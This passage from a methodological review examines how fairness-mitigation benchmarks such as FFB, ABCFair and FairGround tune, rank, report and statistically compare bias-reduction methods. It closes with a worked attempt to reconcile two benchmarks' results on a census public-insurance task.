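The last row is weak evidence for Narla's argument that post-processing can introduce unfairness where there was little before. One of the three increases is from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two are on loans to agricultural businesses, and the larger, with gradient boosting, is from 0.009 to 0.031. That model had originally predicted default for only about 2% of borrowers, which left little room for a gap. The new cutoffs maximised balanced accuracy and raised the predicted default rate to between 16% and 19%. The ratio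 between partnerships and corporations improved from 0.653 to 1.042.

The one "near-fair" model that improved shows the same problem. On consumer loans, gradient boosting had a gap of 0.024, but it predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Post-processing brought the ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in each quarter, twice the true default rate of 20%.

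Narla's comparison therefore changes both the fairness constraint and the goal used to choose the cutoffs at once. This also affects the accuracy figures, such as the 15.9 points gradient boosting lost on the law school data. As Narla acknowledges, separating the two effects would require a baseline whose cutoff also maximises balanced accuracy. The study is a good reason to check small groups and choose cutoffs on new data, but it tests only one fairness method, so it can't show whether another would do better.

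### Tuning the baseline and the methods

A weak baseline makes every fairness method look better. Suppose the unmitigated model has 80% accuracy with default settings and 85% after tuning. A tuned fairness method with 84% accuracy would seem to gain four points over the default model, but it loses one point compared with the tuned model.

In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) found this imbalance in the code of Friedler and colleagues' suite, which tuned the fairness methods but left the base models for pre-processing and post-processing at their default settings. To test the effect, they ran logistic regression and decision trees on German Credit, with and without tuning, combined with several fairness methods, in 1,344 runs with 16 random seeds. In many cases, tuning made the models more accurate and their fairness less variable. Schelter and colleagues suggest that the unstable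 results in Friedler and colleagues' study may come partly from the untuned base models, but they couldn't reproduce those results directly, and German Credit is a small dataset.

They also tried leaving numeric columns on their original scales, as both Friedler and colleagues' suite and AIF360 did at the time. On a dataset of 118 firefighters seeking promotion, logistic regression then often scored below 50%, which would make it a very easy baseline to beat. Decision trees were unaffected.

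The fairness methods' training settings matter too. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran FFB's seven methods on seven tabular datasets. FFB uses one training setup per dataset, and they tried seven, varying the batch size, learning rate and network size. On Adult, HSIC did best with FFB's setup, but PRemover and DiffDP matched or beat it with some of the other setups. With very large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, while AdvDebias and LAFTR gave good fairness scores.

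Ganesh and colleagues then compared only the best models from each method and found several competitive methods on almost every dataset. They conclude that most methods perform similarly once tuned, so users can choose by other criteria, such as speed. That is plausible, but their evidence doesn't show the methods are equal. On Adult, they call only three of the seven methods excellent. All seven were competitive on German Credit, but differences are hard to detect with so few people. They also don't mention using separate validation data to choose the best models, and picking the best of many noisy results can hide real differences.

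Tan and colleagues found something similar with images. After more than 10,000 GPU hours of tuning, most fairness methods did not clearly outperform a well-tuned baseline with no fairness mitigation. The optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a network during training) and its learning rate greatly affected both accuracy and fairness.

### Tuning budgets

A tuning budget is the number of settings, or the amount of computing time, that each method gets. Budgets differ widely between studies:

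| Study | Tuning for each method |
| --- | --- |
| Narla | none |
| ABCFair | one training setup, usually five fairness strengths |
| FFB | one training setup per dataset, several fairness strengths |
| Ganesh and colleagues | seven training setups, three fairness strengths |
| Cruz and Hardt | 50 random settings per type of base model |
| Tan and colleagues | a separate search on every dataset |

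Equal budgets can mean different things. In Cruz and Hardt's experiment, Exponentiated Gradient worked with four types of base model and so got 200 tries per dataset, while FairGBM works with only one and got 50. Giving every method the same number of tries also favours slow methods. On the ACS income task, Ganesh and colleagues needed about 7 minutes to train DiffDP and 10 to train HSIC, so a researcher could try about 40% more settings with DiffDP in the same time. Equal time is more useful for someone with limited computing power, while equal tries is better for finding out what a method can do. A results table should give both the number of tries and the time used for each method.

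### Choosing settings without the test data

Tuning must not use the test data, because the best result among many is partly luck. Suppose 50 settings of a method all have a true accuracy of 84%, and a benchmark measures each on 1,000 people. If the measurement errors were independent, the best setting would score about 86.6%. A method with only five equally good settings would reach about 85.3%, so the first method would appear better just because it had more tries. In practice the settings are tested on the same people, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

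Researchers should choose each method's settings using validation data. To compare methods at a gap of 0.05, they discard every setting with a larger validation gap and keep each method's most accurate remaining setting. They then report that setting's accuracy and gap on the test data, even if the test gap is 0.06.

According to Schelter and colleagues, Friedler and colleagues' code chose the fairness methods' settings on the test set. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) has a milder version of this problem. It gives every fairness method the same base model, which makes the comparison fairer, but it picks that model from 100 random settings mainly by its loss on the test data. The order of the methods is probably still about right, since they share the model, but their accuracies are likely slightly too high.

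Results chosen on validation data often look worse on test data, even in a correctly run benchmark. Tan and colleagues selected settings that, where possible, improved accuracy for both groups over the baseline. The method DFR achieved this improvement on the validation data for all seven datasets, but on the test data for only two.

### Reporting the trade-off

The simplest way to report a method is to give one accuracy and one gap. This hides what happens at other levels of fairness, where the order of two methods may reverse:

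| Gap | Method C | Method D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 86% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 80% | 83% |

A paper that reports only the first row would recommend method C, and one that reports only the last would recommend D.

A full trade-off curve solves this problem, but it may not show how many models were used to produce it. Researchers often plot only the Pareto front, the operating points that no other point beats on both accuracy and fairness. In Cruz and Hardt's plots, the front for each fairness method combines up to 50 models, while the post-processing curve comes from a single model. A front drawn from test results also shows only the trade-offs that were possible in hindsight. A user has to pick a setting before seeing those results and may pick a worse one.

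*Best accuracy under a limit.* For each comparison in ABCFair, Defrance and colleagues set three limits on the fairness violation and report the best performance each method achieves under each limit. This suits a bank that has to meet a fixed limit. But the limits are arbitrary, and a small change in one can leave a cell in the results table empty. When ABCFair measures demographic parity on decisions and treats each attribute separately, eight of the ten methods have no result under the two stricter limits. An empty cell may mean that the method can't meet the limit, or that nobody tried a strong enough setting.

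Filled cells can mislead too, because they don't give the actual violation. In the same comparison, Exponentiated Gradient has an accuracy of 72.3% under a limit of 0.50, compared with 78.8% for the unmitigated model. The unmitigated model's own violation is 0.50, so the limit requires almost no improvement in fairness and doesn't explain the 6.5-point gap. Exponentiated Gradient has the same accuracy under a limit of 0.30, so its weakest setting may already have been quite strict, or its underlying model may have been worse than the unmitigated model. Unprocessing could help distinguish these explanations.

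*A random baseline.* Fairea tests whether a method does better than making a model's predictions partly random. Suppose we overwrite a random share of predictions with "refuse", and that refusing everyone would be right 75% of the time. Overwriting three quarters of the predictions cuts the gap to a quarter of its size and moves accuracy three quarters of the way to 75%. For methods A and B from the start of this section, with their assumed starting gaps, the comparison looks like this:

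| | Accuracy before | Gap before | Random overwriting, gap 0.05 | Fairness method, gap 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 87% | 0.20 | 78.0% | 84% |
| B | 83% | 0.06 | 81.7% | 82% |

Method A beats the random baseline by six points, and B barely beats it. Comparing these margins is better than comparing final accuracy or accuracy lost, because the margins account for both starting points. They still don't show how B would do on A's model.

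Randomly flipping predictions between yes and no, instead of overwriting them, would give baselines of only 59% and 77.5%, which are much easier to beat. The baseline also needs many runs. *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software* (2023), for example, trains the original model 50 times, repeats the random changes 50 times for each trained model, and averages the results.

*Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) describes the five regions into which Fairea sorts results. A method is "win-win" if it improves both accuracy and fairness, "lose-lose" if it worsens both, and "inverted" if it improves accuracy but worsens fairness. If it improves fairness but lowers accuracy, it is "good" when it beats the random baseline and "bad" when it doesn't. Methods A and B would both be "good", so the label doesn't show the large difference between them.

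The regions are more useful for finding failures. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied them to 17 methods, or 12 if versions of the same method count once. In 25% of cases, the methods made both fairness and performance worse. Few researchers run this check. Hort and colleagues found that 254 of 308 experiments compared a fairness method with the original model, but only 13 used a random baseline.

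*Curves across cutoffs.* The 2025 FairPrep trains one model on the original data and another on the altered data, then tries every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99 for each. Oldfield and colleagues plot balanced accuracy and a fairness metric against the cutoff. On Adult, Reweighing kept most fairness metrics closer to zero across the range, with similar balanced accuracy. These plots show whether a result depends on a single favorable cutoff, which the other formats can hide. But they vary only the cutoff, which is the same for everyone, and keep the strength of the fairness method fixed, so they are not the usual trade-off curves.

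They can also make extreme cutoffs look fair. At a cutoff of 0.01 a bank approves almost everyone and at 0.99 almost no one, so the gap in approval rates is tiny at both ends. The same cutoff can also approve a different share of applicants after Reweighing, because the method changes the scores. If the bank approves 30% of applicants at 0.5 before Reweighing and 40% afterwards, part of the change in the gap may come from the extra approvals. Comparing the two models at the same approval rate would remove that effect.

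## Random variation, failed runs and rankings

Two benchmarks that use the same data, metric, base model and level of fairness can still rank methods differently, because the order can change when an experiment is rerun. A rerun usually changes the data split and the random seed, which determines things like a neural network's starting weights. Accuracy usually changes little between runs, but fairness scores can change a lot.

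### Why fairness scores vary more than accuracy

Suppose the bank tests a model on 800 older and 200 younger applicants, of whom 640 and 100 would repay. The model has an accuracy of 85%, and approves 80% of the repayers in each group. Accuracy uses all 1,000 people, so its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The gap in true positive rates uses only the repayers, and its precision depends mostly on the smaller group:

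standard error of the gap = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 640 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 4.3 points

One more rejected younger repayer lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and that group's true positive rate by a full point.

Retraining can also move errors from one group to the other. If a new model approves ten more of the older repayers and ten fewer of the younger ones, its accuracy stays at 85%, but the gap grows from 0 to 11.6 points.

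Han and colleagues ran FFB's unmitigated baseline ten times, and the results mostly show the same pattern. The table gives the standard deviations across runs, in percentage points.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACS income, race | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Adult, sex | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Bank, age | 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
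| COMPAS, race | 1.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| German Credit, age | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Photographs (smiling), sex | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Bank is a much larger dataset than COMPAS, but its gaps vary more, probably because its smaller age group has only about 1,070 people and each of the ten runs split them between training and testing. The photographs are an exception to the general pattern, perhaps because one or two runs trained badly and made more mistakes about both sexes, which would lower accuracy without changing the gap much.

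### New splits, new results

Friedler and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2018. They ran each method on ten random splits of five datasets, using two thirds of the records for training, and found that a single method's results could differ greatly between splits. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, a method by Zafar and colleagues seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its fairness varied so much that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to prefer it. They recommend reporting results over a moderate number of random splits.

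They also suggest that fairness methods may be more brittle than people had thought. Their experiment can't quite show this, because each new split changes the test set as well as the training set. Their smallest dataset has 118 firefighters, so each test set has about 39. A method could learn the same rule every time and still get different scores on different sets of 39 people. Untuned base models may also have added to the variation, as Schelter and colleagues argue.

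To separate the two causes, researchers can retrain the model on different samples and compare its predictions for the same people. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures this agreement as self-consistency, the chance that two models trained on different samples make the same prediction for a person. Suppose the bank trains 100 models. If 90 approve an applicant, two models picked at random agree about 82% of the time. If only 50 approve, they agree about half the time, and the applicant's result depends on which model the bank happened to keep.

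*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's dissertation, reports that this variation is so large for some people that the decisions about them are effectively arbitrary. It tests a remedy that combines many models and declines to answer when they disagree too much. The remedy did reasonably well on accuracy and fairness, but Cooper and colleagues conclude that arbitrariness is too common for such metrics to deserve much weight in practice.

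That conclusion is stronger for a bank than for a benchmark. An applicant receives one decision from one model, so a good average over 100 models doesn't ensure that the decision is fair. A benchmark compares training procedures, which an average over many runs describes fairly well. If a method makes no prediction for some people, the table needs an extra column for the share of each group that receives one. Otherwise the method can improve its scores by skipping hard cases.

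Other researchers have tried to stabilise the methods or change the test set. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, combined eight fairness methods with four ways of pooling several models, because the effect of a fairness method often changed from one data split to another. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) argues that random test sets can give inaccurate fairness levels and uses propensity scores to choose the test data. A propensity score estimates how likely someone is to belong to a given group, based on the other columns in the data, and lets researchers match similar people across groups. Matching changes what is being measured as well as how much the results vary. If younger applicants have shorter credit histories, matching on credit history hides the harm to them from a model that penalises short histories. Results on matched and random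 test sets therefore need separate columns in a comparison table.

### Unstable training

Han and colleagues also tracked scores during training. On tabular data and images, fairness varied much more between runs than accuracy did, and LAFTR had the steadiest fairness of the methods tested. A method's score can therefore depend on when training stops. FFB cuts the learning rate to a tenth every 50 steps and stops training once the rate is below 0.00001, which gave stable fairness scores. Their results on text are unclear, because they report the opposite pattern to tabular data in the discussion, but say in the caption under the same curves that fairness varied more than accuracy.

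AdvDebias, FFB's adversarial method, was the least predictable. With most methods, a stronger fairness setting gave a smaller gap, but AdvDebias's results were scattered, and the gap was hard to control with its setting. A likely reason is that AdvDebias trains two competing networks, so a small change in one alters what the other learns.

If an adversarial method's results vary widely and a researcher keeps only the best ones, its trade-off curve may consist mostly of lucky runs. Rerunning each chosen setting with new seeds would show whether the results hold up. The training setup may also explain some of the variation, since AdvDebias gave good fairness scores in some of the setups that Ganesh and colleagues tried.

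### FairGround's 5,440 runs

The FairGround experiment has the widest range of datasets of the comparisons discussed here, with 136 scenarios and five splits of each. Simson and colleagues used two pre-processing methods, Disparate Impact Remover (which makes the distribution of each column similar across groups) and Learning Fair Representations (LFR). They also used four in-processing methods, Adversarial Debiasing, Grid Search Reduction, Meta-Algorithm and GerryFair. The charts label the post-processing method "CalibratedEqOdds", but the text gives it a different name.

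Simson and colleagues subtracted the baseline's score from each method's score on the same scenario and split. Many of the differences were 0.01 or less, so the methods often barely changed the scores. When the changes were larger, fairness usually improved and accuracy usually fell.

LFR, Grid Search Reduction and Adversarial Debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions varied widely and no method was consistently first. LFR also sometimes failed to run, and Adversarial Debiasing often lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for fairness.

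Part of this instability must be noise. If two methods both change the gap by less than 0.01 and the standard error is several points, their order is nearly random. Simson and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each seed, which keeps all of that noise in the rankings. They could estimate its size by comparing rankings from two seeds of the same scenario. If these rankings agreed no better than rankings from two different datasets, the choice of dataset would explain little of the instability.

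To find out when methods work, they trained a random forest for each method to predict its change in score from the properties of a dataset. For the equalized odds metric, the most important property was how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. This property mattered for all seven methods, while the difference in base rates mattered a lot for some and hardly at all for others. For demographic parity, the most important property was the average correlation between the sensitive attribute and the other columns, followed by the difference in base rates. Adversarial Debiasing depended more on the format of the data, such as the shares of yes/no and whole-number columns.

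These importance scores don't show whether a property helps or hurts. A simple explanation for the main result is that a model can discriminate more when other columns reveal the sensitive attribute, which leaves a larger gap for a method to reduce. The property might then predict how large the gap was before the method was applied, rather than how well the method reduced it.

### Methods that never come first

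Simson and colleagues also checked which methods ever came first on demographic parity and on the datasets of other suites. The table uses the version of their results reprinted in Simson (2026), *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*. "EO" means that the method came first at least once on equalized odds, and "DP" means the same for demographic parity. The usual three datasets are Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

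| Method | Usual three | Friedler and colleagues' five | Seven from AIF360 | Five from ABCFair | All 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disparate Impact Remover | neither | EO, DP | DP | EO, DP | EO |
| LFR | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP | neither | EO, DP |
| Grid Search Reduction | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP |
| Adversarial Debiasing | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP |
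| Meta-Algorithm | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP |
| GerryFair | neither | neither | EO, DP | EO, DP | EO, DP |
| CalibratedEqOdds | neither | neither | neither | EO, DP | EO, DP |

Three methods, including CalibratedEqOdds, never come first on the three usual datasets, but each comes first at least once on the five from ABCFair. LFR comes first at least once on the usual datasets but never on ABCFair's. A researcher might therefore discard CalibratedEqOdds and keep LFR after using only the usual datasets, or do the opposite after using only ABCFair's.

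However, the table's standard for success is low. Four methods came first on equalized odds within the usual three datasets, and six did so within ABCFair's five. Both counts exceed the number of datasets, so Simson and colleagues must have counted ties, or counted seeds or sensitive attributes separately. A method may have been counted as a winner because of a single lucky split.

Chance alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose all seven methods were equally good and each dataset had one random winner. A given method would then have a (6/7)³ = 63% chance of never coming first on three datasets, but only a 0.1% chance on 44. If each of the five splits had its own winner, three datasets would give 15 chances, and the probability of never coming first would be about 10%. So by chance, between one and four of the seven methods would never come first on the usual three datasets, compared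 with three in the experiment.

The table also shows Disparate Impact Remover coming first on demographic parity in three of the smaller collections but never across all 44 datasets, which is odd because the 44 include the smaller collections. The collections may use different sensitive attributes for the same dataset, or the entry may be a mistake. It is safer not to cite this entry until someone checks the results.

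### How adding a method can change the winner

Rankings have another weakness, which remains even when every score is exact. Suppose method A beats method B on three of five datasets. A's ranks are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.4. B's mean is 1.6, so A wins. Now the benchmark adds a third method, C:

| Dataset | Order without C | Order with C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C |
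| 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, A | B, C, A |
| 5 | B, A | B, C, A |
| Mean ranks | A 1.4, B 1.6 | A 1.8, B 1.6, C 2.6 |

B now wins, although no score for A or B has changed. C never comes first and has the worst mean rank, but it pushes A into third place on the two datasets where A was behind.

C always ranks just behind B, as a slightly weaker version of the same method might. Including close variants of a method can therefore improve its mean rank relative to its rivals. Benchmarks often include such variants. For example, ABCFair has two Fairret methods, and FFB has three methods that add the same kind of penalty. The top-ranked method can therefore depend on which other methods a suite covers, and can differ between two suites even if they agree on every score they share.

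Counting head-to-head wins avoids this problem, since A beats B by three datasets to two whatever else is in the table. But it doesn't always produce a winner. If the methods rank A, B, C on one dataset, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third, each method beats one rival and loses to the other. The full table of head-to-head results would at least show this cycle, whereas the mean ranks would all be tied.

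### Ranks, averages and normalised scores

Mean ranks ignore the size of each difference, while average scores can depend too much on one bad result. *Open Source Library*, a collection on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and data), includes a table that shows both problems. It gives each fairness method one score per scenario, with higher scores presumably better. These are its results for two census tasks and Adult:

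| Scenario | Correlation Remover | Reweighing | Disparate Impact Remover | LFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACS income, race | 0.876 | 0.839 | 0.842 | 0.731 |
| ACS income, sex | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.835 |
| ACS public insurance, race | 0.8764 | 0.8765 | 0.875 | 0.851 |
| ACS public insurance, sex | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.839 |
| Adult, race | 0.922 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.870 |
| Adult, sex | 0.877 | 0.875 | 0.666 | 0.878 |
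| Mean score | 0.881 | 0.866 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Mean rank | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

LFR ranks last in five of the six scenarios, but its mean score is slightly higher than that of Disparate Impact Remover, which scored very poorly on the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute. Disparate Impact Remover's mean rank is one full place better than LFR's and equal to Reweighing's. Each of the four methods ranks first in at least one scenario, but when Correlation Remover isn't first, it trails the leader by less than 0.002. Treating scores within 0.01 of each other as ties would keep such small differences from affecting the ranks.

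Many benchmarks adjust scores before averaging them, because a gap of 0.05 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. Suppose the unmitigated baseline has a gap of 0.20 on dataset 1 and 0.01 on dataset 2:

| | Gap on dataset 1 | Gap on dataset 2 | Mean gap | Mean change from baseline | Mean share of baseline gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | −0.050 | 0.75 |
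| Method B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.035 | −0.070 | 1.125 |

B is better by the first two averages, but A is better by the third because B's extra 0.01 on dataset 2 counts as doubling the gap. The methods tie at 0.71 with a geometric mean of the shares.

Subtracting the baseline, as Simson and colleagues do, makes small effects easier to see and never changes the order of mean scores if every method has a result on every dataset. But random variation in the baseline then affects every method's score, so an unusually unfair baseline run makes all the methods appear to help. In FairGround, the baseline is a logistic regression, so the change for Adversarial Debiasing also includes the effect of switching to a neural network.

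Han and colleagues instead divide both accuracy and fairness by the baseline's values and plot the results from all datasets together. From these plots, which cover 27,568 runs, they conclude that HSIC has the best overall trade-off. HSIC penalizes statistical dependence between a model's predictions and the sensitive attribute. It did especially well on tabular data and less well on images.

This is reasonable evidence that HSIC is a strong method for tabular data, but weaker evidence that it is the best. Han and colleagues judged the plots by eye, without an average rank or a significance test in the main comparison. An easy check would be to repeat the comparison without any datasets that have little disparity to reduce.

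### Missing cells and failed runs

Averages become even less reliable when some methods have no result on some datasets. Suppose methods E and F have these gaps, and E crashes on the last two datasets:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of available results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method E | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | failed | failed | 0.050 |
| Method F | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.084 |

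F is fairer on every dataset that both completed, but E has the better average because its average omits the hard datasets, where it failed. The same thing happens when a results table combines suites that used different datasets.

Simson and colleagues chart the failed runs in FairGround by method, as technical errors or timeouts. The chart's scale reaches 400, and each method had 680 runs, so one method may have failed in more than half of them. The total of 5,440 runs includes these failures, so fewer than 5,440 models had scores to compare.

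Whether a run fails can depend on the computer as much as on the method. Simson and colleagues reran failed experiments up to three times, with fewer running at once. The time limit was 2.5 hours for the second and third attempts and 5 hours for the last. A slow method might complete more datasets on a faster machine, so a table that includes timeouts should give the time limit and the hardware.

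LFR sometimes failed because its calculations didn't converge or because its altered data had only one outcome left. If the software doesn't report an error in the second case, the failed run can be mistaken for a perfectly fair result, because a model trained on a single outcome gives everyone the same prediction and all the gaps are zero. The model's balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5, which makes the run easy to find and mark as failed.

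A benchmark can handle failed runs in several ways, which measure different things. Comparing methods only on datasets that all of them completed is fair to the methods, but one method that fails often can eliminate most of the datasets. Ranking failures last measures reliability and quality together. Substituting the unmitigated baseline's score shows what a user would get by falling back on the ordinary model. For most purposes, it is best to compare each pair of methods on the datasets that both completed and report the number of failures in a separate column. For each missing result, the table should also show whether the method crashed, ran out of time or was never tried.

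### Testing a lead across datasets

To check whether A's lead over B is more than luck, researchers can use a paired test, which looks at the difference between the two methods on each dataset. This removes the large variation between datasets, since a hard dataset is usually hard for both methods.

The simplest version, the sign test, counts wins. If the methods were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of winning on any dataset, and one of them would win on all five datasets by luck 6.25% of the time (2/32). This test can therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold with five datasets, and a lead of three to two is no evidence that either method is better. With 22 datasets, A needs at least 17 wins to reach that threshold.

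The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring direction, and compares the total ranks of A's wins and B's wins. Suppose A wins on seven of eight datasets. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.07 whatever the sizes. The signed-rank test gives 0.016 if A's one loss is the smallest difference, and 0.20 if it is the largest. The signed-rank test is more informative, as long as a difference of 0.03 means about the same on each dataset.

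Each dataset should contribute one difference, averaged over its splits. Treating five splits of 44 datasets as 220 separate results would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Splits of the same dataset overlap. When two thirds of the records are for training, any two training sets share about two thirds of their members on average. For a test within one dataset, a common correction replaces the usual standard error, s/√k for k splits, with:

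s × √(1/k + test size / training size)

With ten splits and half as many test records as training records, the corrected standard error is about 2.4 times the usual one.

Variants of one dataset aren't independent either. Suppose method A beats method B on all ten of FairGround's ACS entries, and B beats A on COMPAS and Bank. A two-sided sign test on these twelve results favours A, with a p-value of 0.04. But the ACS entries all come from one survey, and averaging their ten differences so that the survey counts once puts B ahead two to one. That may be too strict, because the ACS tasks do differ, so it helps to report the result both ways.

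The same caution applies to a collection that Simson and colleagues built to be diverse. Their algorithm keeps adding scenarios whose pattern of score changes across methods is, on average, negatively correlated with the patterns of those already chosen. The larger version has 22 scenarios from only 12 sources. Six of the scenarios are from the ACS, including the full and small versions of the public insurance task, both with race as the sensitive attribute. The algorithm also selects for disagreement, so a finding that no method wins across the collection is partly a result of its design. The collection is useful for finding a method's weaknesses but poorly suited to estimating how often it wins.

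Different studies can share evidence in the same way. As Narla points out, comparative studies often reuse the same few datasets, so three papers that favour one method on Adult and COMPAS are closer to one finding than to three.

Comparing many methods also makes false positives more likely. Seven methods make 21 pairs, and if all were equally good, about one pair would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 21, so A must then beat B on 19 of 22 independent datasets instead of 17.

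### When there is no clear winner

"No clear winner" is the right conclusion when random variation could explain the differences between the leading methods, or when the leader changes with the choice of average, the list of methods or how related datasets are counted. The conclusion is more useful with an estimate of how large the difference could be. Suppose A's gap is 0.5 points smaller than B's on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 point worse to 2 points better. A bank that cares only about differences of 3 points or more can treat the methods as equal. With an interval from 8 points worse to 9 points better, the benchmark would be too small to show whether the methods differ by that much.

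Even when a benchmark has no winner, some methods can clearly do badly, and it is worth naming any that rarely improve on the baseline or that crash on a third of the datasets. One method may also win on one kind of data, as HSIC may on tabular data, but if researchers noticed this only after looking at the results, they need to test it on new datasets. A bank with a single dataset can use the benchmark to pick three or four candidate methods, then run them on that dataset with many splits.

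## A worked case: can two published benchmarks share one table?

FFB and ABCFair both include the census task of predicting who has public health insurance. They also share some code, because Defrance and colleagues took their versions of LAFTR and Prejudice Remover from FFB. If any two suites can share a results table, it should be these. Copying the published numbers for this task gives:

| | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity violation, on decisions |
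| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFB, unmitigated baseline, by sex | 71.9% | 75.3% | 2.1 |
| ABCFair, unmitigated baseline, two groups | 78.8% | 81.2% | 0.11 |
| ABCFair, LAFTR | 78.9% | – | at most 0.10 |
| ABCFair, Prejudice Remover | 78.9% | – | at most 0.05 |

LAFTR is no more accurate than its own baseline, so its seven-point lead over FFB's baseline is not a gain from the method. It would also be wrong to conclude that LAFTR removes nearly all of the unfairness, because the 2.1 is in percentage points, while ABCFair's violations are relative to the overall rate. The table has no FFB results for the two methods because Han and colleagues report only the baseline for this task.

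### Why the baselines differ

The seven-point gap exists before any fairness method acts, so it must come from the data or the training.

| | FFB | ABCFair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 138,554 | 1,138,289 |
| Place (probable) | California | whole United States |
| Share without public insurance | 63% | about 70% |
| Features after encoding | 1,696 | 113 |
| Hidden layers | two of 256, or 512, 256 and 64 | 512, 256, 64 and 32 |
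| Learning rate at the start | 0.01 or 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Length of training | 150 steps | 40 passes through the data |
| Runs, each with a new split | 10 | 5 |
| Number after the ± sign | standard deviation | standard error |

The row counts are the best clue to where each benchmark's data come from. *ACSIncome* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2018 California data for the census income task, which have 195,665 rows. FFB's income task has the same number, so its insurance task is almost certainly Californian too. ABCFair's insurance task has far too many rows for a single state. Its count matches the one Ting got by rebuilding the task from its original description, as reported in *Britney's datasets*, a page on the data-sharing site OpenML. If both suites used 2018 data, everyone in FFB's version of the insurance task is also in ABCFair's,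 and they make up about 12% of it.

This difference alone could explain the accuracy gap. A model that predicts "no public insurance" for everyone would be right about 63% of the time on FFB's data and 70% on the national data. Both baselines beat that model by between eight and nine percentage points.

The two models still differ in quality. ABCFair's AUC is six points higher, and AUC doesn't depend directly on the share of people who have insurance. This may be because eligibility for public insurance differs between states, which makes the state a useful input in national data but not in Californian data.

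Most of the 1,696 features in FFB's insurance task probably come from income, because FFB seems to turn each distinct income into its own yes/no feature. Its employment task has nearly the same columns but no income, and only 187 features after encoding. With this encoding, a model has to learn about incomes of $12,000 and $12,100 separately, as if they were unrelated categories. ABCFair has only 113 features, so it can't be encoding income this way. ABCFair also drops ancestry and the specific types of disability, while FFB seems to drop only the sensitive attribute under test.

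Han and colleagues give two incompatible learning-rate schedules. In one appendix, the rate starts at 0.001 and halves every 50 steps. In another, it starts at 0.01 and is divided by 10 every 50 steps, for 150 steps in total. The second is more likely, because it reaches their stopping rate of 0.00001 at step 150, while the first would need 350 steps, and the example commands published with their code also use 150. The size of the network is also uncertain, since an appendix describes two layers of 256 units but the printed code for adversarial debiasing has three layers.

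If a step means one batch, 150 steps is only about five or six passes through FFB's training data, compared with 40 in ABCFair. For each task, Defrance and colleagues also chose the network and training settings by how well the baseline performed on validation data. FFB's baseline may be undertrained, but the published results aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from the other two.

### Converting the fairness scores

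For the baseline by sex, Han and colleagues report a difference of 2.09 points between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, and a ratio of 91.26%. Together these give both rates:

larger rate = 0.0209 / (1 − 0.9126) ≈ 0.239

smaller rate = 0.239 − 0.021 ≈ 0.218

The larger sex group makes up 56% of the data, so the overall rate is about 0.229. On ABCFair's scale, the violation is:

0.0209 × 0.56 / 0.229 ≈ 0.051

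The published accuracy provides a check on the recovered rates. By those rates, about 22.9% of people get a positive prediction and 36.7% actually have public insurance. With FFB's F1 score of 52.9%, the correct positive predictions must be 15.8% of everyone. That leaves 7.1% false positives and 20.9% false negatives, for an accuracy of 72.0%, compared with the published 71.9%.

The conversion is still approximate because it uses averages over ten runs and assumes that each test set has the same mix of sexes as the full data. The ratio has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so a typical single run would have a violation between about 0.036 and 0.066. Neither the approximations nor this variation is large enough to raise the violation to ABCFair's 0.11.

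ABCFair's violation of 0.11 may not be for sex. Defrance and colleagues use sex, age and race as sensitive attributes for this task, but neither in the paper and supplement nor in their introduction to the code do they specify which one the binary format uses. If it is sex, ABCFair's violation is about twice FFB's. If it is race, ABCFair's violation is nine times the converted FFB figure of 0.012. If it is age, FFB has no comparable figure. Checking the dataset code should settle this in a few minutes. Until someone does, the two numbers shouldn't share a column headed "sex".

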